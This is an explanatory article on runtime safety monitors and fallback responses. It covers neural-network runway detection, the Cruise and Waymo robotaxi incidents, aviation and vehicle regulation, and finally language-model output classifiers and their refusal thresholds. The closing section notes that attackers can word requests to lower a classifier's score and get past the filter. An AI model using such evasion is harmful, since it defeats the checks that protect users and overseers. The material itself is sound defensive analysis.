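One large box may enclose a lot of empty space. Suppose a layer has two neurons. On some training images, the first gives values from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second from 1.0 to 1.4. On the others, the first gives 2.0 to 2.6 and the second 0.1 to 0.3. A single box around all the activations runs from 0.2 to 2.6 and from 0.1 to 1.4, so it accepts a new image with activations of 1.2 and 0.7, although no training image produced activations near that point. Engineers therefore sort the activations into clusters and draw a box around each, which in this example would reject the new image because it falls outside both boxes.

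Even a perfectly ordinary image sometimes falls outside a box. If a neuron has produced *m* values in training and the next one comes from the same distribution, the chance that it sets a new maximum or minimum is

2 / (*m* + 1).

With 5,000 training images, an ordinary new image has about a 0.04% chance of falling outside the training range of a given neuron. A monitor that checks a layer of 100 neurons could therefore reject up to 4% of ordinary images. Widening the ranges slightly reduces these false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more of the unusual images.

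### Checking the answer

The remaining checks use the network's output. Many networks give a confidence score, but a wrong answer can have a high score. Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, although networks trained on the same images may all make the same error.

For a runway, geometry offers a more concrete test. If the runway is *W* metres wide and the aircraft is *d* metres away, its width in the image is roughly

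*fW* / *d* pixels,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose *f* is 2,000 and the runway is 45 metres wide. It should be 30 pixels wide at 3,000 metres and 60 at 1,500. If the navigation system gives a distance of 1,500 metres and the network marks a runway 30 pixels wide, at least one of them is wrong.

The system can also compare each frame with previous ones. An aircraft landing at 72 metres per second (140 knots) with a camera that takes ten frames a second moves 7.2 metres between frames. At 1,500 metres the runway should therefore grow from 60 pixels to 60.3. A jump to 80 pixels would be evidence of an error, as would a runway that vanishes for one frame and returns in the next.

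A network that identifies the wrong one of two parallel runways passes both tests, because its answer has the right size and changes smoothly. Comparing the result with a position from another sensor could reveal the mistake. A disagreement does not show which source is wrong, as with the two angle-of-attack sensors on the redesigned 737 MAX. That is acceptable if the system responds by abandoning the landing, which is the safe choice whichever source is wrong.

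### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

OOD detection assumes that a network works well on images like its training data and less well on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). In Dario and colleagues' summary of the argument, unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. A network may find the runway correctly in an unfamiliar kind of haze but fail on an image that closely resembles its training data. A good safety monitor should therefore reject the inputs on which this particular network fails, whether or not they are familiar. The 2023 paper uses the term "model scope" for the inputs that a network handles acceptably.

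This goal is difficult because nobody can map the full model scope, which would require knowing the right answer for every possible image. A monitor can learn only from successes and failures that somebody has already observed. Caution is also a reason to reject unfamiliar images even when the network is right about them, because engineers have no evidence that it will be right about the next one.

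Dario and colleagues respond by keeping both kinds of monitor but separating them more strictly. Three of the five authors also wrote the 2023 paper. Under their definitions, an OOD monitor may examine only the input and related measurements. Any monitor that uses the network's internal values or output is an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, and researchers should judge it by how well it detects wrong answers. This group now includes activation boxes and most of the methods that earlier papers called OOD detection. They separate the two because an odd activation may come from an odd image or from the network's misreading of a normal one, and the activation alone isn't enough to tell which.

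The distinction also affects how engineers build the boxes. Dario and colleagues, following the 2023 paper, recorded activations only from training images in which the network had found the runway correctly. An activation typical of the network's mistakes can therefore fall outside the boxes, even if it was common in training.

### A test on runway images

To compare the three kinds of monitor, the researchers trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, to draw a rectangle around the runway. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The researchers used a strict standard, counting an answer as correct only if the overlap between the detector's rectangle and the true one was at least 70% of the total area the two covered.

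Three measures describe each monitor. The safety gain is the share of all images on which the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected the result. The residual hazard is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted the result. The availability cost is the share on which the detector was right and the monitor rejected it anyway. For every 1,000 images, the results were:

| Monitors | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected |
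|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Flight conditions (ODD) | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image statistics (OOD) | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Activation boxes (OMS) | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| ODD and OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take the combined gain as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement one another, but they conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

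The results look weaker when compared with rejecting images at random. Together, the three monitors rejected 408 of 1,000 images, including 97 of the detector's 202 errors. Rejecting 408 images at random would catch about 82 errors. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images. The activation boxes improved most on chance, with 40 errors among their 106 rejections, compared with about 21 expected by chance. The images rejected by the image statistics included 41 errors, compared with 39 expected by chance.

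The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the design conditions even when the detector gets them right. About a fifth of the test images were outside the six ranges. An aircraft on a normal approach would rarely be outside them, so the monitor should reject a smaller share of images in service. The detector was also small, and all the images were synthetic, so the error rates are weak evidence of how a product that a manufacturer might try to certify would perform.

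A second experiment altered the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three strengths. The flight data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not have detected the alterations. The image statistics were far more useful here. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected every one of them. The activation boxes caught fewer than 6% of these errors. One reason may be that they check the values behind each detection, so they have nothing to check when the detector finds no runway.

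But the OOD monitor caught the errors by rejecting almost everything. In the strongest fog, the detector was still right on 71% of images, but the monitor rejected 95% of all images. This illustrates the 2023 argument, since the images were unfamiliar but most of the answers were correct. With medium-strength frosted-glass blur, however, the detector was wrong on 39% of images and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors, presumably because this blur hardly changes the four properties.

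Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in series. The ODD check comes first and the OOD check second, since neither needs the network's answer. The OMS check then examines the network's answers on the remaining images, so it doesn't have to process the corrupted images that it handles badly. They also call for better ways to choose the data for training and testing monitors, and for a wider set of measures to weigh safety against availability.

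### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

The detector in this test was wrong on one image in five. A landing system fit for service would have to be wrong far less often, and as errors become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false.

Suppose 10 frames in 10,000 are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms

and

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false ones.

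Only 9 alarms in 209, or about 4%, are true. A monitor with the same error rates may look excellent in a laboratory test where half of the images are dangerous, because 98% of its alarms would be true when danger is that frequent.

At ten frames a second, an approach from 3 nautical miles takes about 77 seconds and produces 770 frames, so 10,000 frames cover about 13 approaches. The monitor would raise about 15 false alarms on each approach. If a single alarm made the aircraft abandon the landing, it would almost never land. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09% without the monitor detecting fewer out-of-range images.

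### Waiting for several frames

A camera takes many pictures of the same runway, so the monitor does not have to act on a single frame. It could, for example, trip only if it flags at least three of the last five frames.

If the errors in different frames are independent, this helps in both directions. The chance of three or more false flags among five safe frames is about

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² ≈ 0.00008,

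which gives less than one false trip in 10,000 frames, instead of 200. If a danger lasts for five frames, the chance of flagging at least three of them is 99.1%, compared with 90% for a single frame.

Waiting for the third flag delays detection by at least 0.2 seconds after the danger begins, and in a five-frame window the delay may reach 0.4 seconds. In that time the aircraft flies between 14 and 29 metres and, on a 3° descent, loses up to 1.5 metres of height. This hardly matters three kilometres from the runway, but at the near end of the approach path in the table, 0.4 seconds is a fifth of the roughly two seconds left before the aircraft reaches the runway. The rule also misses any danger that lasts only one or two frames. If the 10 dangerous frames in the example were scattered one by one, the monitor would almost certainly miss them all, though a single bad frame does little harm if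 the navigation software also averages over time.

Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so it is optimistic to treat their false flags as independent. Dario and colleagues kept all the images of a runway in the same part of their training data because the images are so alike that splitting them would have trained the detector on near-copies of its validation images. False flags therefore tend to cluster on particular runways, such as one with an unusual surface. In the extreme case, the 2% false-flag rate comes entirely from one approach in fifty, on which the monitor flags every frame. Waiting for three flags out of five then removes none of the false trips, and one landing in fifty ends in a needless climb. A longer window would add delay without removing any of them.

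The test by Dario and colleagues treated every image separately, so it does not show how much a real monitor would gain from waiting for more images before deciding. Aviation engineers have long combined measurements over time in conventional tracking software. *CoDANN II*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, discusses this method alongside out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as part of safety assessment.

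### After the alarm

An alarm about an image is useful only if the aircraft can do something safe without the camera. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a component whose assumptions no longer hold should report an unknown or degraded result instead of passing on a doubtful answer. The receiving software must be able to recognise such a report. Ariane 5's main computer, for example, mistook diagnostic data for measurements and steered by them.

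In a landing, the usual response is a go-around, in which the aircraft stops descending, climbs away and tries again. This requires engine power and knowledge of the aircraft's attitude and height, but not its exact position relative to the runway, so the aircraft can do it using other instruments. A false trip delays the landing by a few minutes and burns some fuel. If the cause persists, as when fog covers the airport, the second approach will also trip the monitor, and the aircraft will need a different landing aid, a pilot who can land by eye or another airport within reach.

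Taxiing is more forgiving than landing because an aircraft on the ground can stop. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes an early experiment with runtime assurance for learned vision, in which Cofer and colleagues put monitors around a neural network that used camera images to guide a taxiing aircraft. As on the X-62A, the safety case rested on the monitors and the fallback. According to EASA, the European regulator, Boeing has since studied an AI-based automatic taxiing system under a partnership with the agency. Even a taxiing system must be able to determine where it may stop, though, because stopping in the middle of an active runway would be a poor response.

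### What EASA proposes

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a draft included in its list of *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), the draft applies to AI that helps people or works alongside them, and covers ethics and human factors as well as assurance. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as technology-neutral, so manufacturers can probably choose between boxes, statistics and other monitors.

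EASA classifies AI by how it works with its human user. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI cooperates with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention. A camera system would presumably be Level 1 if it shows a pilot the runway's position, Level 2 if it steers while the pilot supervises, and Level 3 if it lands an uncrewed aircraft. The November draft does not cover Level 3. EASA addressed Level 3 and reinforcement learning in a draft concept paper in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. Concept papers are guidance and precede binding rules.

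In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This evidence includes robustness tests and performance monitoring. The agency suggests that authorities ask where the domain's boundaries lie, whether validation covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service.

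Much of this concerns monitoring over weeks or months, which is different from a check that must reject an image within a fraction of a second. Other sources show that EASA's approach also includes live checks. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* lists real-time monitoring that the system stays within its design domain as part of what EASA calls explainability. Torens and Gupta read the certification guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation, and as calling for a check that those conditions match the training distribution. In the runway study's terms, these are an ODD monitor and something close to an OOD monitor. The support for checks on the network's output is less specific. EASA's conference paper includes the question of how an operator detects unexpected behaviour, but does not prescribe a test of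 each answer.

Developers also have to decide how to write down the operating domain. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA's guidance depends on a defined operating domain but gives developers no further help in defining one. The paper proposes a table format and a process for doing so. Monitoring depends on this definition because a monitor can enforce only specified limits. For example, an engineer must choose a minimum visibility and a sensor to measure it before the runway study's requirement of clear daylight can become a range check.

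EASA's conference paper also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It calls for authorities to consider whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Boeing should have considered this when it assumed pilots would react within three seconds. A pilot who faced 15 false alarms on each approach would soon ignore the monitor.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

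The AI Act applies to aircraft mostly through aviation law. Only a few of its articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products under certain sector laws, including aviation law. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules. These requirements include Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The original Act added this duty to only some of the articles under which the Commission makes aviation rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends the duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. The amendment's recitals describe this as a technical correction. Certification and enforcement remain with the existing aviation authorities.

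The duty covers AI systems that are safety components. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A network that guides a landing meets the second condition. A learned monitor that checks the network for errors seems to meet the first, so the AI regulations may apply to the monitor as well as the network. A manufacturer could avoid this for some checks by using fixed rules instead of a learned model, as in the ODD monitor.

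"Taken into account" is weaker than "applied". The Commission must consider the Act's requirements but may adapt them to aviation's methods. A manufacturer's duties will therefore depend on the text of the aviation rules. The specifications in NPA 2025-07 were still a proposal in September 2026.

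## Driverless cars: when stopping is the safe action and when it is not

Most protective responses in automated cars end with the car standing still, because a car can stop within seconds, while an aircraft that abandons a landing has to keep flying. Stopping is usually much safer than driving on without knowing what is ahead. But a stopped car can be dangerous on a motorway or in the middle of a junction, and hundreds of cars that stop together can block traffic across a city.

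### Reasons to stop, and ways of stopping

Some automated cars, such as those that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, need a driver who can take over when the system asks. Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, although staff in a control centre can advise them.

Several kinds of event can end normal driving. The car may be about to leave its operational design domain, either predictably, such as at the end of a motorway, or suddenly, such as when heavy rain starts. The monitors that detect this resemble those used for camera-based landing. A sensor or another part may also fail, or the car may hit something. Sometimes every part works but the software's interpretation of the scene is uncertain, for example when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

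The mildest response is to slow down. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs

*v*/2 + *v*²/8 metres

to stop. If its sensors can see 100 metres ahead, it can drive at up to 95 km/h and still stop within that distance. If a fault reduces their range to 40 metres, the limit falls to 58 km/h. The car can continue its journey, as a fail-degraded system in the terms of Stolte and colleagues.

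The car can also ask a human for help, but it has to drive or wait safely until the human responds. If nobody responds, or there is no time to ask, it can stop in its lane or pull over. Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes, but it leaves the car in the path of traffic. Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but the car must steer using its sensors, and it may be stopping because those sensors are unreliable.

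Engineers call the final state a minimal risk condition, and the driving that leads to it a minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), who cites this definition in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading because the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. A car stopped on a railway crossing could meet the SAE definition, but would not be in a safe state as Stolte and colleagues define it.

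### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, one of them, with nobody on board, was crossing a junction next to a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was in the crosswalk ahead, against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

Koopman reconstructs what the robotaxi did next from two reports that Cruise commissioned, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent:

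| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to the car's video and sound |
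| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h) and seriously injured her.

The monitor detected the collision but triggered the wrong response. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the collision software selected a response based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would pull over after many collisions and stay where it was after others. The software labelled this frontal impact as a lateral one, so the car pulled over.

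The mistake happened partly because the car's own shape hid the pedestrian from its laser scanners at close range. The software had also lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person.

A map error contributed to the dragging. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. With a correct map, it might have had no reason to move.

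The car stopped because a check on its own motion detected a slipping wheel, though the software did not identify the cause. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). A simple monitor limited the harm after a more sophisticated one had misinterpreted the scene. But it took two seconds to respond to the spinning wheel, and the car then took another three to slow gradually to a stop.

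### When to move after a collision

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote assistants, who connected within five seconds. Before it moves, a car should at least know where every nearby pedestrian is, including any who might be underneath it.

After an unclear collision, a driverless car should stay still by default, because moving when someone is trapped underneath does far more harm than waiting when nobody is. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. A car that has just lost track of a pedestrian and then hit something cannot be that certain, so it should pull over only with positive evidence that the space under and around it is clear.

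Staying still can also be dangerous, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car or an ambulance may be unable to pass. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have led designers to favour pulling over quickly. That preference may have made this collision worse.

The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report does not give the new criteria, so outsiders can't tell how often a car with the updated software would stay stationary unnecessarily or move when it should not.

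The update changed what the car does after a collision, but the car had also braked late. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet ahead. According to Koopman, braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, but the car sped up slightly.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of pedestrian conflicts, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025 because the recall addressed how the cars behaved after a collision and Cruise had ceased operations. It did not publish a conclusion on whether the cars had been careful enough before a collision.

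### How many Waymo cars stopped in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car is unsure and asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, then waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

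The best figures come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least 120 seconds and counted as needing outside help, an average of about two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

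The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) seems to have counted stops as cars when it reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since only 829 cars were there. Its count of at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand is consistent with Waymo's figures, because it is 4% of the 1,593 stops.

The number of cars that halted at dark signals is harder to establish. Waymo's total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, and the filing does not separate the causes. The total also excludes waits shorter than two minutes, which can still block a junction. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most encounters did not end in a long stop.

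SFCTA reports that the stopped Waymo cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

### Why the requests piled up

A small team of assistants can normally support a large fleet because cars need help at different times. If each of 829 cars needed an assistant for one minute in every hundred, about eight would need one at any moment on average. The number would hardly ever exceed 20, so a team of 20 would be ample.

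This calculation assumes that the cars' problems are independent, which a power cut makes false. Suppose each of the 20 assistants takes half a minute per request, so that the team can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after 20 minutes there are 200 cars in the queue. The next car to ask must wait

200 / 40 = 5 minutes.

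In a real fleet, a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly, but the car may hold up others behind it. The actual staffing is unknown because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet size.

Waymo's account fits this pattern. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and not adapted them to its current fleet size.

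The power cut caused trouble for every car and also overloaded the fallback they all shared. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the cars' design also contributed, because each car waited for an answer even when the queue was long.

According to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to do with a system that handles each car's request separately.

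### The same rule for one car and for a fleet

If the Cruise car had waited for a remote assistant after the collision, the pedestrian would probably have avoided much of her injury. During the power cut, however, cars that waited for one blocked the streets. Waiting is useful only if somebody answers soon, except after a collision, when a car should stay put even if the answer is slow, since moving may injure someone. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, a long wait adds little safety and obstructs other traffic.

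An insulin pump that has stopped delivery resumes after two hours even if nobody responds. A car waiting at a junction could have a similar limit. After a minute without an answer, for example, it could cross when the junction is clear or turn off and park. This fallback would not depend on a shared team, so it would still work when the team is overloaded. But it would need reliable perception, and could be dangerous if the car had asked for help because it could not see the junction properly.

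A fleet also needs its own limits, because an operator that watches only individual cars may miss an obstruction caused by hundreds of cars that each made a correct decision. The operator could monitor the length of the queue and stop sending out new rides when the average wait exceeds, say, 30 seconds.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can act sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests and more of them cross without confirmation. If staff had been catching real mistakes through some of those requests, they will now miss more of them. Waymo has published the number of dark signals its cars crossed, but not the error rates with and without the check.

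The improvements also addressed only power cuts. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the controls emergency workers use to move a car by hand had reportedly not worked as designed.

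A fleet can also stop because of a fault in the system that runs it. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Some were on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Extra remote staff would have helped in San Francisco, but they may not help if the cars can't respond to them.

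### What California's regulators did

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether robotaxis are safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates their passenger service.

New California DMV rules, approved on 28 April 2026, address several of the problems seen in the power cut. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. When they receive a message that officials have closed off an emergency area, they must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report immobilised vehicles, give emergency workers access to manual controls, and meet new standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff. The DMV can limit how many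 cars a company runs or where they operate.

The announcement does not mention the power cut, and some of the rules take effect in stages. It also mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for its own remote assistants and no minimum number of assistants. A company could therefore answer the fire brigade within 30 seconds while its cars wait much longer for help.

In January the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo about the stoppages. Waymo replied that they raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission's current rulemaking. In May the Commission's staff asked for more information about how Waymo protects riders during major disruptions. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, found the answer "responsive" and approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. That finding meant only that Waymo had supplied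 the information, and did not show that its measures work.

San Diego's public transport agency had objected to the expansion, citing the power cut and warning that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. The CPUC's staff ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the DMV regulates safe operation on the road. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal from September, covers permits, exemptions, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on the power cut. Neither the CPUC nor the DMV appears to have published a finding on whether Waymo's design or staffing was at fault.

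The DMV has been stricter about cars that failed to stop. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways after robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). These incidents look like missed detections, the opposite of the needless waits at dark signals.

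### UN Regulation 157

Many countries outside the United States approve new vehicle models under common United Nations rules. The most detailed of these on handing control back to the driver or stopping is UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, brake and accelerate on motorways and similar roads, but a driver must be available to take over. The United Nations lists Regulation 157 as in force since 22 January 2021.

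When the system can't continue, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It must keep driving while it waits for the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. During the manoeuvre it should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so that drivers behind have time to react. After a severe fault, it may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder. A separate emergency manoeuvre covers imminent collisions.

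The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h and had them stop in their lane. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes and for the minimal risk manoeuvre, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records. The higher speed makes the location of the stop much more important. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds it gives the driver. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another

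36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres.

The car therefore travels more than half a kilometre after the request. At 60 km/h it travels about 200 metres in total. If the system can handle only a certain stretch of motorway, it has to issue the request well before that stretch ends. It must also still be able to drive during those 10 seconds, so its designers can't treat immediate shutdown as the safe response to every fault.

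The regulation also limits the car's state in normal driving. In the original formula, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the minimum distance to the vehicle in front is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres. If another vehicle cuts in, the system must restore the distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. A brief breach of the minimum distance therefore does not trigger a shutdown.

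### EU Regulation 2022/1426 and the AI Act

A robotaxi has no driver to receive a takeover request. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, and defines the minimal risk condition in much the same way as SAE J3016. The vehicle must aim to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The braking limit is again 4 metres per second squared, with an exception for severe faults. The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after a self-check or a human operator confirms that the cause is gone.

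The last rule would have prohibited Cruise's restart only if the checks were good enough to detect that moving was unsafe. A car that misclassifies a collision as a minor side impact may also fail to detect that.

A working draft from the European Commission (2021), apparently an early version of this regulation, refers to limits on fog, rain, snow, wind and temperature, and to whether a vehicle crosses junctions automatically or with human approval. In the margin, reviewers discussed whether a vehicle without a driver should issue a takeover request at all, or send a request to a control centre instead. The power cut in San Francisco showed that a design that relies on a control centre also needs a plan for when the centre is too busy to answer.

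As with aircraft, Article 15 of the AI Act applies to these driving systems only through sector law, here the EU's rules for approving vehicles. Until the Commission adapts those rules, a manufacturer's concrete duties on takeover times, braking and stopping come from Regulations 157 and 2022/1426.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the package as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation is number 185, and the drafters amended its fallback requirements shortly before adoption.

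Regulation 157 sets fixed times and braking limits for one kind of system. The new regulation instead requires a manufacturer to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have an internal system for managing safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). This approach can cover many kinds of vehicle, and an approval authority could use it to ask what happens when a whole fleet stops at once. But the result depends heavily on how critically the authority examines the manufacturer's argument.

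The regulation has been adopted but is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls it a draft and sets out how countries can object to it or decline to apply it. Regulation 157 took effect exactly six months after its own notice. On the same timetable, the new regulation would start to apply at the end of January 2027.

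## Language models: output filters and fallback to a weaker model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An engineer can cap the number of tokens in an answer, but no numerical range separates safe text from dangerous text. The same paragraph about a virus may help a nurse or somebody planning an attack. Providers therefore train classifiers, separate models that estimate how likely a request or answer is to belong to a forbidden category. Because this estimate is a number, the system can apply a range check to it and trip when it passes a threshold.

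### From a score to an action

The first check usually scores the request before the model answers, and if the score is above the threshold, the model never processes the request. Some requests that look harmless can still lead to forbidden answers, so a second check scores the output as the model writes it. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, the classifier scores them in batches of 50, and the system shows tokens immediately, the user can see up to half a second of forbidden text before the system stops the output. Holding back each batch until the classifier has scored it prevents this but delays the answer by half a second.

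When an output filter trips, the system can refuse the request, stop in the middle of an answer, or pass the conversation to a weaker model. Refusing is like stopping delivery from an insulin pump. It is simple and does little harm if the user can do without the answer. Passing the conversation to a weaker model still gives the user something useful, which changes where the threshold should be.

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm from answering a harmful request, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

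*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If *C* is 1 and *H* is 999, the threshold is 0.1%. If a weaker model's answer preserves 90% of the value, *C* falls to 0.1 and the threshold falls to about 0.01%. A provider with a good fallback can therefore justify blocking much more. The calculation assumes that the weaker model can't do the same harm and that the score is a true probability. The score is no longer a true probability if an attacker words a request to lower it.

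Nobody knows *H* for a language model, so developers tend to start from how many refusals users will put up with, rather than from the point at which danger begins, as with the heated vessel. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set their thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Developers who set thresholds this way must then find out by experiment how many attacks get through. As with the landing images, most alarms may be false when real danger is rare.

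### Constitutional Classifiers and their cost

The American AI company Anthropic published its best-known filter design in January 2025. Developers use a written "constitution", which describes forbidden and allowed content, to generate artificial examples for training the filter's classifiers. The design mainly targeted content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot. They also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, even after the developers reduced this overhead by building the classifiers from a smaller model.

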